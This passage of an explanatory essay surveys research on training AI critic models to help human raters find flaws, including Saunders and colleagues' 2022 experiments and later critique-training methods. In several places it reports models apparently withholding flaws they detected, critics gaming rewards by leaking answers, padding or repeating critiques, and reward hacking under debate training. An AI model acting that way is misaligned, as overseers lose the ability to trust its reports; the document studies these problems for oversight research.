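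The main reply concerns cases where nobody knows the right answer. Saunders and colleagues cite Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun's argument for training AI systems to follow steps that people can understand, rather than training them directly for good outcomes. Outcomes are a fine training signal when they are quick and easy to observe. When they are hard to observe or years away, developers will be tempted to use a substitute, and they will have little idea how a system trained on it behaves in new situations. People can inspect a critique for this kind of error, at least if they are able to check its claims, but they can't inspect a discriminator's score in the same way.

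This reply doesn't apply to every model that gives reasons. If a judge's verdict doesn't follow from its explanation, reading the explanation doesn't protect the rater from a bad verdict. A critique without a verdict avoids this problem because it hardly matters why the model wrote it. For example, the rater can read the coronavirus answer and check whether its last sentence is irrelevant. But this check doesn't show whether the model detected other flaws and left them out, as the 2022 models apparently did in some cases.

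Saunders and colleagues also give an example in which a critic could find a problem that a discriminator would miss. Suppose a type of security vulnerability is common but nobody knows about it. People label code that contains it as safe, so a discriminator trained on their labels learns to do the same. A critic instead learns which criticisms people accept after checking them. It might therefore describe the vulnerability, and a programmer who had never thought of it could confirm that it is real. Correct labels would be better, but nobody can provide them. The programmer will still miss the vulnerability if the critic can't explain it in a way they understand.

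## Why a critique may be easier to check than the answer it criticises

The example of the unknown vulnerability depends on flaws being easier to confirm than to find, and so does the general case for critics. The argument that Saunders and colleagues make has four steps:

1. Some flaws are hard for raters to find.
2. Raters can easily confirm these flaws once somebody points them out.
3. A model can therefore learn to find them from raters' confirmations alone.
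4. Raters who see the model's critiques judge answers better than raters who work alone.

The researchers call the second step a key assumption. Their example is a bug in a program, which is easier to verify than to find.

### An unsatisfied clause

One of the artificial tasks the researchers built for their models shows the difference clearly. Each question is a logical formula with nine variables, *a* to *i*, each either true or false. The formula is a list of clauses such as (¬g ∨ f ∨ a), which means "g is false, or f is true, or a is true". The task is to choose values that make at least one part of every clause true.

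In the published example, the answer makes b, d, g and i true and the other five variables false. The critique is that the clause (¬g ∨ f ∨ a) is not satisfied. A rater can check this by looking up the values of g, f and a. Since g is true and f and a are false, all three parts of the clause fail and the answer is wrong. The rater doesn't have to read the rest of the formula or know how to find a better answer.

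When a formula has 1,000 clauses, a critique that identifies the bad one can save a rater from reading hundreds of others first. But to be sure that an answer is right, a rater has to read all 1,000, and a critic that finds nothing wrong doesn't shorten this work unless the rater already trusts it.

The critique saves far more work if the answer is that no choice of values satisfies the formula, because a critic can refute this by giving one that does. Without the critique, the evaluator might have to search for it. Nine variables allow only 512 choices, but 50 allow more than a quadrillion, and no known search method is fast for every formula.

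### The analogy with complexity theory

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. NP contains those for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "yes". The standard example is finding values that satisfy a formula. Most computer scientists believe NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

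Saunders and colleagues borrow an analogy from the 2018 paper on debate, in which a person is like a computer with limited time and a model is like one with unlimited power. They then ask what people could train such a model to do with different kinds of feedback.

| What people do | What the model can learn | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Write answers for the model to imitate | Problems people can solve (P) | 0 |
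| Judge answers, as in ordinary RLHF | Problems whose answers people can check (NP) | 1 |
| Judge critiques of answers | Problems where people can recognize a valid critique of a bad answer | 2 |
| Judge critiques of critiques | Problems where people can recognize a valid reply to a bad critique | 3 |

The levels belong to the polynomial hierarchy. A typical second-level problem is to decide whether there is an answer to which no valid critique exists. For example, given a formula with nine true-or-false variables, a to i, an answer is a choice of values for a to e that is meant to keep the formula true whatever values f to i take. A critique is a choice of values for f to i that makes the formula false, and a rater checks it by filling in all nine values. The rater would have to try all 16 combinations of f to i to confirm a good answer without help, or about a trillion combinations if there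 were 40 such variables instead of four.

There are two ways to use critiques at this level. Training can penalize an answer whenever a person accepts a critique of it, which is a very short form of debate. Or people can judge the answer themselves after reading the critiques, as in recursive reward modeling. Asking people to edit answers doesn't obviously get beyond P, because people still have to produce the better answer. Saunders and colleagues therefore expect editing to become less useful as models improve.

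### What the analogy does not prove

A minor problem with the analogy is that every level of the hierarchy would collapse into P if P equaled NP. A more serious practical problem is that the critic may not find a valid critique even when one exists. The analogy avoids this by assuming the model has unlimited computing power, but a real critic that misses the four decisive values will let a bad answer through.

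The analogy with complexity theory assumes a rater who never makes mistakes. A critique in logic can be checked by substituting values for the variables, but no such procedure can determine whether a summary should have mentioned a particular detail, such as church bells. Complexity classes also describe how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with the size of the problem, whereas a rater has perhaps ten minutes to judge one summary of fixed length.

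The 2022 results don't follow the hierarchy either. The discriminator belongs to a lower level than the critiques, but it was better at picking out honest summaries. Saunders and colleagues think larger models could change this.

The researchers' experiments also provide little evidence about the third step of the argument. The critic learned mainly by imitating critiques people had written, which is training at the lowest level. The researchers used raters' confirmations to train a helpfulness score, which they then used to rank critiques. They describe the result as using models to make raters more careful, since the critic learned from the same group of raters it later helped. This is useful, but it is a smaller claim than teaching a model to find flaws no rater would have found.

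### Whether judging is easier than making

Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, argues more broadly in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is generally easier than generation, so people can supervise work they couldn't do as well themselves. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check.

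Leike's most interesting evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. When two committees reviewed the same papers, they still agreed on 77% of the decisions. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5%, and the real committees could also have agreed because they overlooked the same errors.

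Leike gives several exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature. Buyers of nutritional supplements would need a laboratory to evaluate them, and the market is full of poor products. Code that may be malicious is also much harder to judge if nobody dares to run it, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

The post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that checking seems generally easier than generating only because people think of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. One commenter answers that a person who can't tell whether a program stops can send it back and ask for a clearer one. Another replies that this won't be enough against an adversary, who will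 look for programs that seem clear but aren't.

For critics, the relevant comparison is between finding a flaw and confirming it, rather than between writing an answer and judging it. The first commenter notes that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but usually easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. Leike makes the same argument in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, using the example of a model that writes an entire code base and a second model that points out possible bugs.

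The commenter asked for examples of vulnerabilities that remain hard to confirm after somebody has explained them. The commenter had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. The reply was that people would mostly fail to notice counterexamples even if they were common. In software, though, someone can confirm a vulnerability by carrying out the attack, and there is no equivalent test for a research plan or a summary.

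### Flaws that are hard to point out

Even if raters can confirm every flaw that a critic reports, they may not be able to tell when there are none left. Another commenter on the post describes a loop in which a model reports a problem, people fix it and the model reports the next one. The loop never establishes that the program does exactly what they want. When a critic reports no more flaws, that is evidence that none remain only if the critic is good at finding them, which is hard to establish on tasks where people can't find the flaws themselves.

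Other flaws can't be traced to a particular passage. Suppose every sentence in a summary of a trial is accurate, but the writer has consistently favored the prosecution's evidence. A critic can point out the bias, but the rater has to read much of the transcript to confirm it, which is nearly as much work as judging the summary without help. Marro and colleagues, who require critiques that somebody can check against a short excerpt, acknowledge that their method doesn't suit many subjective judgments.

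A specific critique can still raise a question as hard as the original one. Leike discusses the example of a claim that a large number is prime. Statistical tests can quickly show that the number isn't prime without revealing what divides it, so a critic may know that the claim is false but be unable to name a divisor. Leike suggests that the critic could explain how the test works and people could accept its result as evidence.

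An easily checked critique doesn't help if the model has reliable knowledge that it can't explain. Leike considers a system that predicts biological processes well enough to design a drug but can't tell people why the drug is safe. Leike would have the critic point out that evidence is missing, and people would reject the answer. Marro and colleagues similarly propose that an answer loses if it is too obscure to check. Such rules exclude some answers with hidden flaws, but they also exclude correct answers, and Leike concedes that this loss could be substantial.

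Finally, raters may confirm a flaw that isn't there, as with the false objection about the nine-point circle. Saunders and colleagues tested for this by asking the people who had written misleading summaries to judge other raters' critiques. These writers considered 71% of the critiques valid when raters had help from the model and 73% when they didn't. The model's help therefore didn't make raters noticeably more likely to submit invalid critiques, though more than a quarter were invalid in both cases. The result might be worse with a critic trained on raters' approval, because a persuasive false critique would earn the same reward as a true one.

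In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, is more optimistic about alignment overall than in 2022, but reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks" despite focusing scalable oversight research on them for much of 2025. Leike also notes that people can still read and understand what models produce, and that many current methods won't work the same way when people no longer can.

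### A benchmark that relies on critiques

Marro and colleagues built a mathematics benchmark in which people check individual complaints instead of whole answers. Eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, each wrote a question and an answer in 44 areas of mathematics. A question stayed in the benchmark only if no other model could establish a flaw in the question or its author's answer. The other models then answered it, and the model that wrote the question accepted or criticized each answer. After a short debate, models that weren't involved in the dispute voted on the critique. A unanimous vote was final, and people with a master's degree or doctorate decided the other cases.

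Wrong answers can survive this process and count as correct. To estimate how many do, the researchers used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, to look for contradictions between surviving answers to the same question. It found 160 contradictory pairs among 3,779, or 4.2%. The rate was 14.5% to 18.3% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. These rates miss some errors, because two answers with the same mistake don't contradict each other.

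Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the reference for scoring each model's answers and its verdicts on critiques. GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7% of questions correctly, but its verdicts matched GPT-5.4's 95.3% of the time. They conclude that a judge doesn't need to be able to answer the question.

The second number is much weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the critiques in the benchmark were right. The panels of models unanimously upheld 566 critiques of answers and unanimously rejected 10. A judge that approved every critique would have agreed with these unanimous verdicts 98% of the time.

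The paper also reports an F1 score for each model, which makes it possible to check whether GPT-3.5 did any better than this. The formula is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the share of cases in which GPT-3.5's answer and the reference answer were both "yes", and FP and FN are the shares of the two kinds of disagreement. If the two answers were never both "no", 95.3% agreement would give an F1 score of 2 × 0.953 / (2 × 0.953 + 0.047), or 0.976, which is exactly the score in the paper. The two answers were therefore almost never both "no", and a program that always answered "yes" would have done about as well or better.

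Other results also suggest that the measure is a poor indicator of mathematical judgment. GPT-3.5 scored higher on critiques than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which each answered more than 96% of questions correctly. In one published dispute, an answer confused the Hilbert–Schmidt norm and the trace norm. The critique pointed this out, and the model that wrote the answer admitted the mistake. GPT-3.5 called the critique valid in its explanation but voted against it.

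The ranking of the eight models hardly changed when weak models replaced the human judges. But people had decided only 44 disputes about answers, and the ranking used 1,897 results, so replacing the judges was unlikely to change it much. A better test would include as many plausible false critiques as true ones. The comparison between 15.7% and 95.3% doesn't establish that confirming a flaw is easier than solving the problem, though it may well be.

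### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is easier to judge than an answer, a critique of a critique might be easier still. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 people who had bachelor's degrees and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. At the first stage, people answered a question. At the second, they read two other people's answers and reasoning, then wrote what the study calls a critique, which compared the two and gave their own answer. At the third, people also read two of these critiques before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

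| Questions | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Best vote with equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at every stage, but so did the effort behind each answer. A critique of critiques builds on two answers and two critiques, so it takes about as much effort as five answers. The last column shows the accuracy people could have reached with the same effort by taking a majority vote among five answers or three critiques, whichever did better. One question is worth about 1.6 percentage points, so the extra stage beat voting by more than two questions in mathematics and by at most one in the other four sets.

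People became faster in four of the five sets, which is better evidence that the work got easier. In Chinese reading, the average time fell from 17.8 minutes for an answer to 10.3 minutes for a critique of critiques. Still, these people were choosing an answer after reading other people's reasoning, not confirming a single flaw.

The researchers then had two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, write answers and critiques for people to judge. On harder mathematics questions, people working alone were right 43.8% of the time. This rose to 68.8% when they saw two answers from the larger model and to 70.3% when they also saw its critiques, but fell to 65.6% after another round of critiques. On a harder English test, people were right 34.4% of the time alone, 67.2% with the answers, 64.1% with critiques added and 71.9% after another round. Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers,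 and further rounds had mixed effects. Wen and colleagues had also removed the questions that the models always got wrong, where people probably most need help noticing the error.

When models did all the judging themselves, critiques mostly failed to improve on the models' first answers. These were small models, now well behind the best ones, but their mistakes show how a chain of critiques can fail. On questions that Qwen2.5-14B often got wrong, it chose correctly 55.5% of the time when one of the two answers it saw was right, and 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. Further rounds didn't fix this. It reached the right answer 1.6% of the time when given two wrong critiques, and 1.3% of the time when given two wrong critiques of critiques.

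## How critique-writing models are trained

Much of a critic's training data consists of comments on a model's mistakes, so researchers need a model before they can collect it. Saunders and colleagues therefore gathered their data in three rounds and trained a new model after each one.

In the first round, contractors read short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, and wrote one to eight questions about each. Each question was a request for a summary of one topic, such as the story's setting, and the same contractor wrote the summary. Contractors had to choose topics that couldn't be summarized from a keyword search alone. They also had to include a topic that the passage didn't cover, so that the model would learn to leave the answer empty in such cases. Contractors wrote over 6,000 questions and summaries on over 2,000 passages, and the researchers used them to train a first model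 to write such summaries.

In the second round, raters criticized this model's answers. They usually wrote a refinement with each critique, and each refinement built on the one before, until the rater had nothing left to criticize. In the third round, raters saw 8 to 16 model-written critiques of an answer and marked the helpful ones. They could add their own if the model had missed a better critique.

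| Training data for topic-based summaries | Examples |
|---|---|
| Summaries | 6,235 |
| Critiques | 15,277 |
| Refinements | 14,323 |
| Labels for whether an answer has a flaw | 31,279 |
| Labels for whether a critique is helpful | 41,724 |

Labeling flaws took no extra work because the labels depended on whether raters had written a critique. The researchers also got labels from refinements by counting the last one as flawless and the earlier ones as flawed. They kept about 19,000 critiques from early in the project, when the contractors were still writing ordinary summaries and answers to questions.

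### One model for all the tasks

The researchers trained a single model on all of this data at once. It learned to predict only the text that people had written. For instance, when a rater had criticized a bad model-written summary, the model learned to produce the critique but not the summary.

When an answer was flawed, the training example followed it with the word "Yes" and then a critique, so the same example could teach the model both to detect a flaw and to describe it. Every critique in the training data comes after a "Yes", so filling in that word is enough to make the model write a critique, even if it would have written "No" itself.

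They also tried training the model to write a list of critiques. This might have prevented repetition, such as the five remarks about "principals", but they settled on single critiques to keep the experiment simple.

Training one model to both answer and critique makes missed flaws easier to interpret. A separate critic might miss a flaw because it lacks knowledge that the answering model has. When one model does both jobs, the researchers expect the critic to have whatever knowledge of mistakes the answering model has. This isn't guaranteed, because a model can fail to use in one task what it has learned in another, but joint training rules out the most obvious explanation for a missed flaw.

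Raters found the trained model's critiques helpful more often than those of a general instruction-following model built from the same starting point, but less often than human-written critiques. The general model did surprisingly well given that it had not been trained to write critiques.

### Four tasks with known answers

Nobody can say for certain which summaries are flawless. Saunders and colleagues therefore added four artificial tasks for which a program could judge every answer and every critique:

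- Addition: the model adds two six-digit numbers. A critique names a wrong digit and gives the right one. If the answer to 505,579 + 900,050 is 1,505,629, the critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4.
- 3-SAT: this is the task with logical formulas, in which a critique names an unsatisfied clause.
- Alphabetizing: the model sorts a list of words. A critique names a missing or extra word, or two neighboring words in the wrong order, such as "evolve" before "estimate".
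- Reading comprehension: the model answers several multiple-choice questions about a passage. A critique names a question with a wrong answer and gives the right one.

The researchers chose tasks where a critique is easier to check than the whole answer, and adjusted the difficulty so that most of their models could sometimes succeed. Checking a critique instead of the whole answer saves the least effort in reading comprehension, where it still requires answering one of the questions.

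These models were trained in two rounds. The first used 100,000 questions with correct answers. The second added 100,000 answers from the first-round model, half of them wrong, each labeled right or wrong, and critiques of the 50,000 wrong ones. Each size of model was trained on its own mistakes here, whereas all sizes shared one dataset for the summaries, so comparisons between sizes are not quite equivalent in the two settings.

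### The limits of imitation

A model trained to imitate raters is unlikely to write a critique that no rater would have written, as Saunders and colleagues acknowledge. If every rater overlooks a type of flaw, the training data contains no critiques of it.

Developers can also train the critic to imitate a stronger model, but the resulting critic may judge solutions accurately without helping much to correct them. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model write critiques of solutions to mathematics problems. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter critic on about 10,000 critiques that had reached the right verdict. On problems from AIME25, a 2025 mathematics competition, the critic's share of correct verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the model that had written the solutions revised them using the trained critic's critiques, its accuracy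 rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%.

The critic often reached the right verdict through flawed or superficial reasoning. It also tended to say where an error was without giving usable advice, or to just restate what the problem asked for. This may be because the researchers had selected the training examples mainly by their verdicts.

A critic trained with a reward can go beyond the examples it has seen, because training reinforces any critique that scores well. CriticGPT was trained on raters' judgments of critiques, including critiques of programs with deliberately inserted bugs, and DeepSeek's proof critic was trained on scores that experts gave to proofs. Both approaches need a lot of human judgment. Many researchers have instead rewarded critiques that help a model improve the answer.

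### Rewarding better revisions

An early version, *RL4F* (2023), first trained a critic to imitate existing critiques. It then used reinforcement learning to reward critiques that led to better revisions by a second model, which didn't change during training.

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, applied the idea to conversation, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code. For each answer, their procedure works as follows:

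1. The critic writes four different critiques.
2. The model that wrote the answer revises it five times for each critique.
3. A judge model compares each revision with the original answer. It does this twice, with the order swapped, because judges can favor whichever answer comes first.
4. Each comparison scores 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. The critique's reward is the average of its ten scores.

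A critique whose revisions win seven comparisons, tie one and lose two gets a reward of 0.75, without anyone having to judge the quality of the critique itself.

Training then makes the critic more likely to write critiques with high rewards. The target is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β controls how far the critic may move from its original behavior. Suppose two critiques were equally likely before training and have rewards of 0.9 and 0.5. With β = 0.2, the first should become exp(0.4 / 0.2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the second. A larger β would make the difference smaller.

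The researchers tested the trained critics on new questions, with GPT-4 judging the revisions against the original answers. With a critic based on LLaMA-3-8B, the revisions scored 75.8% before this training and 84.3% after it. With one based on LLaMA-2-7B, the score rose from 70.8% to 81.1%. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model scored 82.2% as a critic without this training.

These percentages look less impressive given that revisions made without any critique scored 72.6%. The untrained LLaMA-2-7B critic was therefore no better than no critique, and the trained one added about nine points. Training critics more directly, on a judge model's preferences between critiques, did little for LLaMA-2-7B and made LLaMA-3-8B slightly worse.

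### Teaching the verdict first

Mathematics problems have known answers, so a program can check whether a revised solution is correct. But Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Critique-RL* that rewarding correct revisions was not enough to produce a good critic. They trained a three-billion-parameter critic on school mathematics problems and tried several versions of the reward.

When the critic received one point for every correct final answer, it became too conservative. It learned to encourage the answering model to keep solutions that were already right, but made little progress on the wrong ones. The researchers then tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. This made the critic too aggressive. Its critiques led the answering model to fix more wrong answers but also to abandon more correct ones.

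In both cases the critic got better at recognizing one kind of solution, right or wrong, and worse at recognizing the other. Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. The first rewards the critic only for correctly judging whether a solution is right. The second also rewards it for correct revisions. A smaller reward for correct judgments and a penalty for drifting from the first-stage model preserve what the critic has already learned. The table gives results for the three-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems.

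| Critic | Final answers correct | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| Trained by imitation | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Reward for revisions only (better of two earlier methods) | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

For a seven-billion-parameter model, the two-stage critic raised accuracy by an average of 9 points across three sets of problems. On one of these sets, the critic trained by imitation lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 59.5%.

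Better verdicts alone can raise accuracy, because the answering model then changes fewer correct solutions. To separate this effect from the quality of the advice, Xi and colleagues used an answer key to determine which solutions were wrong. Accuracy on MATH was still higher with the two-stage critic (53.3%) than with the imitation critic (48.4%), so the two-stage critic's advice had improved too. The critic helped much less when the answering model was far stronger. A seven-billion-parameter critic raised a 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a selection of MATH problems from 79.1% to 80.3%.

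RefCritic also combines the two rewards. The critic gets one point for a correct verdict. If it correctly judges a solution wrong, the answering model writes eight revisions, and the critic gets a bonus equal to the fraction that are correct. If three are correct, the total reward is 1.375. The critic gets no bonus when the original solution was already correct.

This training raised accuracy on AIME25 from 14.4% to 21.2% for one model and from 49.1% to 56.3% for a stronger reasoning model. The bonus for revisions accounts for only part of the gain. For the first model, Tang, Xiang and colleagues trained the critic on verdicts alone for 600 steps, which brought accuracy to 18.5%. Another 300 steps on verdicts alone raised it to 19.6%, and 300 steps with the bonus raised it to 21.2%. For the reasoning model, adding the bonus improved accuracy on AIME25, made almost no difference on a set of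 olympiad problems, and slightly reduced accuracy on AIME24.

By 2026 the combination had spread to less obvious tasks. *ProCrit* (2026) uses it to train a critic for detecting sarcasm in posts with both images and text.

### Critics that train themselves

In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a critic without critiques from humans or a stronger model. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote its own training data. When given only a mathematics problem and a solution to criticize, it often approved wrong solutions step by step, which the researchers call "rubber-stamping". They therefore first showed it a correct solution to the same problem. It worked out the key ideas from this reference, went through the other solution until it found an error, and then wrote a corrected version.

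The same model then checked the correction without the reference. If it found a mistake, the researchers discarded the critique. About half of the 665,000 critiques passed this check, and a balanced set of 170,000 became training data. The researchers left the reference solutions out of the training examples, so the model had to learn to find the errors without them.

The researchers scored the critic on whether its corrections were right. On deliberately incorrect solutions, its score rose from 39.7% to 50.0%. On the model's own solutions, it rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%, which is less encouraging for self-critique. Repeating the process brought further gains in a second and third round.

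The method requires known answers but no human critiques. The researchers started with 452,000 problems and used their known answers to sort other models' solutions into right and wrong. For research plans or summaries, which have no answer key, the model would have no reliable reference to learn from. The self-check also removed a larger share of critiques on hard problems, keeping 92% for a set of school problems and 27% for olympiad problems.

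Two later methods return to the 2022 idea of using one model both to answer and to criticize. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), the prompt determines which of the two the model does. The model in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) criticizes each step of its own reasoning as it goes. Its only reward for criticism depends on whether it correctly judges the final answer, and the researchers rely on this reward to improve the earlier critiques too.

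### Whether a critique that helps a model also helps a person

A critique used for revision has to indicate what the model should do next, but a rater needs to know what is wrong and be able to confirm it. "Add that the king is in a video game" would serve both purposes, while "rewrite the second paragraph with more context" might lead to a better summary without helping the rater identify the flaw.

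Yu and colleagues found some evidence of this difference when they asked people to compare critiques of 200 answers, and then the resulting revisions. The table compares their critic with the one trained on a judge model's preferences between critiques.

| | Revision-trained critic preferred | Tie | Preference-trained critic preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques | 38.0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| Revisions | 47.5% | 25.5% | 27.0% |

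People liked the two critics' critiques almost equally, but the revision-trained critic had a clearer lead after a model acted on them. For conversations, people preferred the other critic's critiques by 42.5% to 25.0%. According to Yu and colleagues, that critic often analyzed errors more thoroughly, but its suggestions were vaguer and it sometimes made mistakes. A rater might reasonably prefer the more thorough analysis, but the test only recorded preferences, so it doesn't show which critic would have helped people judge the answers more accurately.

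The simplest way for a critic to earn a reward for revisions is to give away the answer. If its critique of a wrong solution is "the answer should be 17", the answering model can copy the number and the critic gets the full reward. From that critique, a rater who can't solve the problem learns only that the two models disagree. Tang, Xiang and colleagues removed critiques that might leak the solution from the data for the imitation stage, and their prompt includes the instruction "Do not expose any answer!" But their reward doesn't penalize leaks, so reinforcement learning could still favor them.

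Longer critiques are another possible drawback. During RefCritic's reinforcement learning, one critic's average output grew from about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 3,500, and the other's grew from 3,000 to 8,000. A model can read output of this length in moments, but it is too long for a rater who has ten minutes for each answer.

The quality of a revision also depends on the model that writes it. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, point out that a capable model may improve its answer while ignoring bad advice, and a weak one may be unable to follow good advice. In their experiments on writing tasks, replacing a small critic with a larger one produced critiques that a judge model rated more highly, but hardly improved the revisions on average. Giving the same critique to a larger answering model improved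 the revisions much more.

Kim and colleagues give a judge the question, answer, critique and revision together. The judge scores whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the revision follows the critique, and whether that weakness improves. An eight-billion-parameter critic trained on this score led to better revisions than an untrained 120-billion-parameter critic, and than critics rewarded for the critique alone or the revision alone. Requiring a real weakness brings the reward closer to what raters need. But Kim and colleagues also tailor the critic to one answering model and keep adapting it as that model improves, which could make its critiques less suitable for people.

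For writing and summaries, all of these rewards depend on a judge or reward model instead of an answer key. If that model rewards polish over accuracy, as a hurried rater might, the critic could learn the mistake it was meant to help raters avoid.

Rewards that don't involve revisions also have problems. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a model rewarded for covering the points in human critiques learned to write far too many critiques. A stricter measure of similarity to the human critiques worked at first, but after longer training the model began repeating the same critique. The researchers had to instruct the model measuring similarity to check for repetition.

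Rewarding a critic for convincing a judge of the right verdict matches its actual job more closely than rewarding it only for its own verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes a small test of this, using solutions known to be right or wrong. When the critic's reward depended only on its own verdict, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When it had to convince a judge model, it improved only slowly.

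## Whether critiques help human raters find flaws

Saunders and colleagues tested whether their critic helped people by asking raters to write as many different critiques of a summary as they could. Half of the raters worked alone. The other half also saw up to eight critiques written by the researchers' best model, sorted by helpfulness score, which was displayed. These raters could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it if they wanted.

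The passages were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long (very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words), longer than any the critic had seen in training. The researchers chose long passages because they expected help to make more difference there. Raters had no time limit. The researchers told them to read only as much as they needed, but to take long enough to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time.

Each question came with three answers:

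- one written by the same model that wrote the critiques
- one written honestly by a contractor
- one written by the same contractor to mislead, with a flaw that is hard to notice.

Six raters worked on each question, so every answer had one rater with help and one without. None of them had seen the passage before.

Raters working alone criticized 54% of the model's own answers and gave them an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while assisted raters criticized 78% and gave an average of 4.9. Assisted raters also submitted more critiques of both kinds of human-written answer. Most of their critiques came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of those.

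An earlier version of the experiment varied the number of suggestions.

| Model critiques shown | Critiques submitted per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 6.27 |
| Four | 1.06 | 5.82 |
| Eight | 1.31 | 6.26 |

Help therefore didn't save time, and the main experiment gave the same result. But raters submitted more critiques in those six minutes. They spent about 8.5 minutes per critique without help and about 4.8 with eight suggestions.

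### Finding flaws or accepting suggestions

These results don't establish that assisted raters judged the answers more accurately. A rater who adopted every plausible suggestion would also submit more critiques and give lower ratings, even if the answers were fine. Raters may have edited few of the critiques because the critiques were good, but the low rate of editing is equally consistent with raters accepting whatever seemed plausible.

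The misleading answers provide a control because whoever planted the flaw knows what it is. Contractors had to write something clearly wrong that readers would take a long time to recognize as wrong, for example by contradicting a hard-to-find part of the passage or leaving out an important detail that was easy to overlook. They then wrote the critique that a careful reader ought to make. In one published sample, the answer states that Israeli soldiers came to take Yafa's mother in the winter of 1990. The model's critique correctly states that they took her father, but a rater without help also noticed this error.

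After the experiment, the same contractors checked whether the raters had found the planted flaw. They also judged whether the raters' other critiques were valid.

| Misleading answers | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Valid critiques per answer | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Valid and novel critiques per answer | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

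The ranges are one standard error on each side. The rise from 27% to 45% is about two and a half times the uncertainty in the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in novel critiques is smaller than its uncertainty and could easily be due to chance. The paper's summary says that assisted raters found 50% more of the planted flaws, but 45% is two thirds more than 27%.

Raters who accepted suggestions at random would not have found so many more of the planted flaws, so the model's critiques did help. But they also led raters to write more invalid critiques, because the total rose while the valid share stayed about the same. The figures imply about 0.23 invalid critiques per answer without help and 0.39 with it. Even with eight suggestions and no time limit, more than half of the raters missed a planted flaw.

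Contractors planted these flaws by hand, and the mistakes a model makes on its own may be easier or harder for the critic to detect. The experiment also had no group that saw deliberately false critiques, which would have been the most direct way to measure how readily raters accept such critiques.

### Minor flaws and comparisons

Assisted raters found more flaws at every level of severity, but the biggest increase was in minor ones. They also reported many more additional omissions than additional inaccuracies. Saunders and colleagues concede that some of the critiques found with help were fairly unimportant. Minor complaints may therefore explain part of the drop in ratings from 5.6 to 4.9, since an answer probably looks worse next to a longer list of complaints.

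A more serious weakness is that RLHF usually relies on comparisons, and the model's critiques didn't clearly improve those. The researchers' first experiment used comparisons to test whether critiques made a single rater agree more often with the combined judgment of five raters who had none. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, but the improvement from the model's critiques was small and within the noise. Raters compared answers faster with critiques, unlike in the later experiment, but the researchers dropped this design because it took much more labeling to detect an effect.

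The test was slightly biased against critiques, because if all five unassisted raters overlook the clue about Minecraft, an assisted rater who catches it counts as wrong. But critiques written by people faced the same bias and still helped, so the more likely explanation is that the model's critiques weren't good enough yet. Suggested flaws should also help most when the task is to list flaws, and the researchers say they chose this task partly because they thought an effect would be easiest to measure there.

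### A fact-checking assistant

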